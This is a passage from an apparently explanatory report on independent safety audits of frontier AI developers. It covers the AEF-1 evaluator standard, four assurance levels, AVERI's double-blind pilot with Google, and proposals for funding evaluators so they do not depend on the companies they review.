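Evaluation groups have also tried to define independence themselves. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets a baseline for contracts between developers and outside evaluators. The terms of these contracts had previously varied from one private negotiation to the next.

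Under AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, an evaluator's payment must not depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators also choose what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour and what counts as a failure, so the developer can't confine them to checking an approach it has already picked.

Shares are a harder problem because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that make them. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a strict rule from a 2025 text by Conrad Stosz of Transluce and others, which may be AEF-1 itself. The rule bars people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues would apply that ban only to the lead auditor and let other team members take part if they disclose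 their shares. They point out that former staff of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice.

The looser rule keeps more expertise on the team. But a specialist who holds shares may be the only member who can judge whether a finding is serious, and then the lead auditor's independence offers little protection.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company see draft findings at fixed points, correct factual errors and add context. The auditor would keep the company's comments and include them in the final audit record where appropriate. Disputes the two couldn't settle would go to a process such as arbitration. Under these rules, readers of the Hugging Face investigation might have been able to see what OpenAI said about the draft's emphasis and tone, and which changes followed.

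AEF-1 binds only those who put it in a contract. The people who wrote it also have an interest in the outcome, because their organisations would get much of the work if audits became routine. But most of the rules described here restrict the evaluators and make them harder to hire, so winning business was probably not the only motive.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in depth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's protections are terrible, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe.

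| Level | Time and access | Who audits, and on what terms | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with several versions of one system and some internal information | One organisation or a small team that discloses conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, with logs, decision records and staff interviews | Accredited organisations with several sources of income, disclosed terms and waiting periods between jobs | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
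| 3, high | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

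They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the time of writing, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4, which could support a treaty between rival countries, infeasible. The costs are rough estimates.

The rule against taking the company's money applies only from level 3. The company under examination can therefore still pay for audits at the levels that are practical now, even though Brundage and colleagues think that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated trouble in other industries. They seem to tolerate such payments because a total ban would leave today's auditors dependent on philanthropy.

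The scale helps readers interpret announcements. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI come close to level 2 in length and access to records, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview. At level 1 an auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, so "we found no evidence of danger" should reassure readers much less than it would after a level 3 audit.

### AVERI's pilot with Google

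Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as an action-oriented think tank that would run a few pilots to show that something is possible. It does not aim to be mainly an auditor.

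In its first published pilot, in July and August 2026, AVERI was the outside evaluator in the Google experiment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from the tester. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. The questions came from a reserve set that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never released. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

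The method resembles a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They can agree on a program, inspect it, and run it on both their figures in a sealed computer. An AI test is harder because each side also wants to keep part of its program secret. Software from the non-profit OpenMined restricts the hidden parts to approved operations that can't reach the network. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't read, knowing that the code couldn't send AVERI's questions out of the machine.

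The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Some of Google's code stayed proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead even though nobody could inspect or restrict all of it. Google's own services also signed and checked the evidence of what the computer was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The extra computing cost was under 5%, according to MINT Research, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

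An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the new pilot as the first in which both sides protected real secrets. This is an advance for government testers with classified questions, a use that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) also have in mind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

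The test covered only one model and seems to fall short even of a level 1 audit, which would look at several versions and some of the decisions behind them. AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model performed.

AVERI took no payment. It refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was also an early funder of OpenMined's software. These ties are modest and disclosed, but they show how hard it is to find people in this field who have received nothing from the developers.

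### Separating the fee from the choice

A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Brundage suggested a rule to that effect after the pilot, along with pooled industry funding. British financial regulation offers a partial model. The Financial Conduct Authority can require an expert review of a firm and can appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm pays even when it does. A regulator could do the same with AI developers if it knew the evaluators well enough to choose a suitable one for each job.

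A levy separates an evaluator's funding from the company's approval more completely, because each company pays into a fund whether or not it likes its evaluator. American public companies already pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and both kinds of fee required legislation.

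Companies could also pool money voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that the Frontier Model Forum would start with its founding members' money. This option could begin soonest, but companies could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a trust that began with $130 million to cover six years. The trust protects individual board members, but the board as a whole still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

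Insurers are another possible source of money. Brundage and colleagues like the idea because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares most about losses it has agreed to cover, and might not pay to investigate a catastrophe its policies exclude.

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme. A fund administrator would collect fees on a sliding scale and invite approved evaluators to bid. Each bid would include an evaluation plan, and a committee would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. If several bids qualified, the work would rotate among those evaluators or go to the best bid. The developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but couldn't request a different one in the hope of a more favorable report.

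The evaluator would get paid for finishing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for incident investigations and for retests after repairs, which a fund for first tests alone would not cover. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto these retests or investigations.

### Objections to assigning evaluators

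The cost looks manageable for large companies. A $1 million annual audit would cost a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million 0.2% of its revenue, and two a year would cost 0.4%. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, one annual audit would cost 0.005%. The burden would be greater for small firms, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might give up a product because they couldn't afford even a level 1 audit.

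Outside evaluators are harder to find than the money to fund them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people, including government staff, worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. If ten developers each needed two audits a year, and each audit occupied eight people for three months, the audits would take 40 people working all year. The field could probably supply them, but only by taking them from other work. Permanent teams of ten at each developer would take 100 people.

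The few who are qualified also tend to think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and developers' staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. If a public body assigned evaluators from this group, they would be free of the financial pressure but would still overlook the same risks. Training people from other fields would help, but it would take time.

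Developers will object that an evaluator they didn't choose might leak their secrets or work for a competitor next. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body check evaluators' security, restrict copying, and take away the designation of anyone who mishandled information. The sealed computer in AVERI's pilot protects a model and a set of questions, but it can't protect what an evaluator learns by interviewing engineers. If a developer still refused to share something, an arbitrator would decide the dispute, and the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the developer could no longer pass by withholding information.

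The body that assigns evaluators could itself be captured. Under the present system, a lenient auditor misjudges only its own clients, but a lenient fund administrator could send weak auditors to every developer. To guard against this, Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the fund's management, publishing its rules and having outsiders audit its accounts every year.

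Those measures protect it better from industry than from politicians. The June draft would have CAISI license evaluators, and the FRONTIER AI Act would leave that to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. The political pressure on CAISI in 2026 shows how exposed such an office can be. An administration that wanted a favoured company to pass could pressure the licensing office without contacting an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental body might be safer, like the non-profit that accredits engineering degree programmes in the United States.

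Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular way of paying auditors because there is little evidence comparing the alternatives, but they wanted auditors to become less directly dependent on the companies they audit by the end of 2026. The White House accord set the same date for its signatories to hire auditors of their own.
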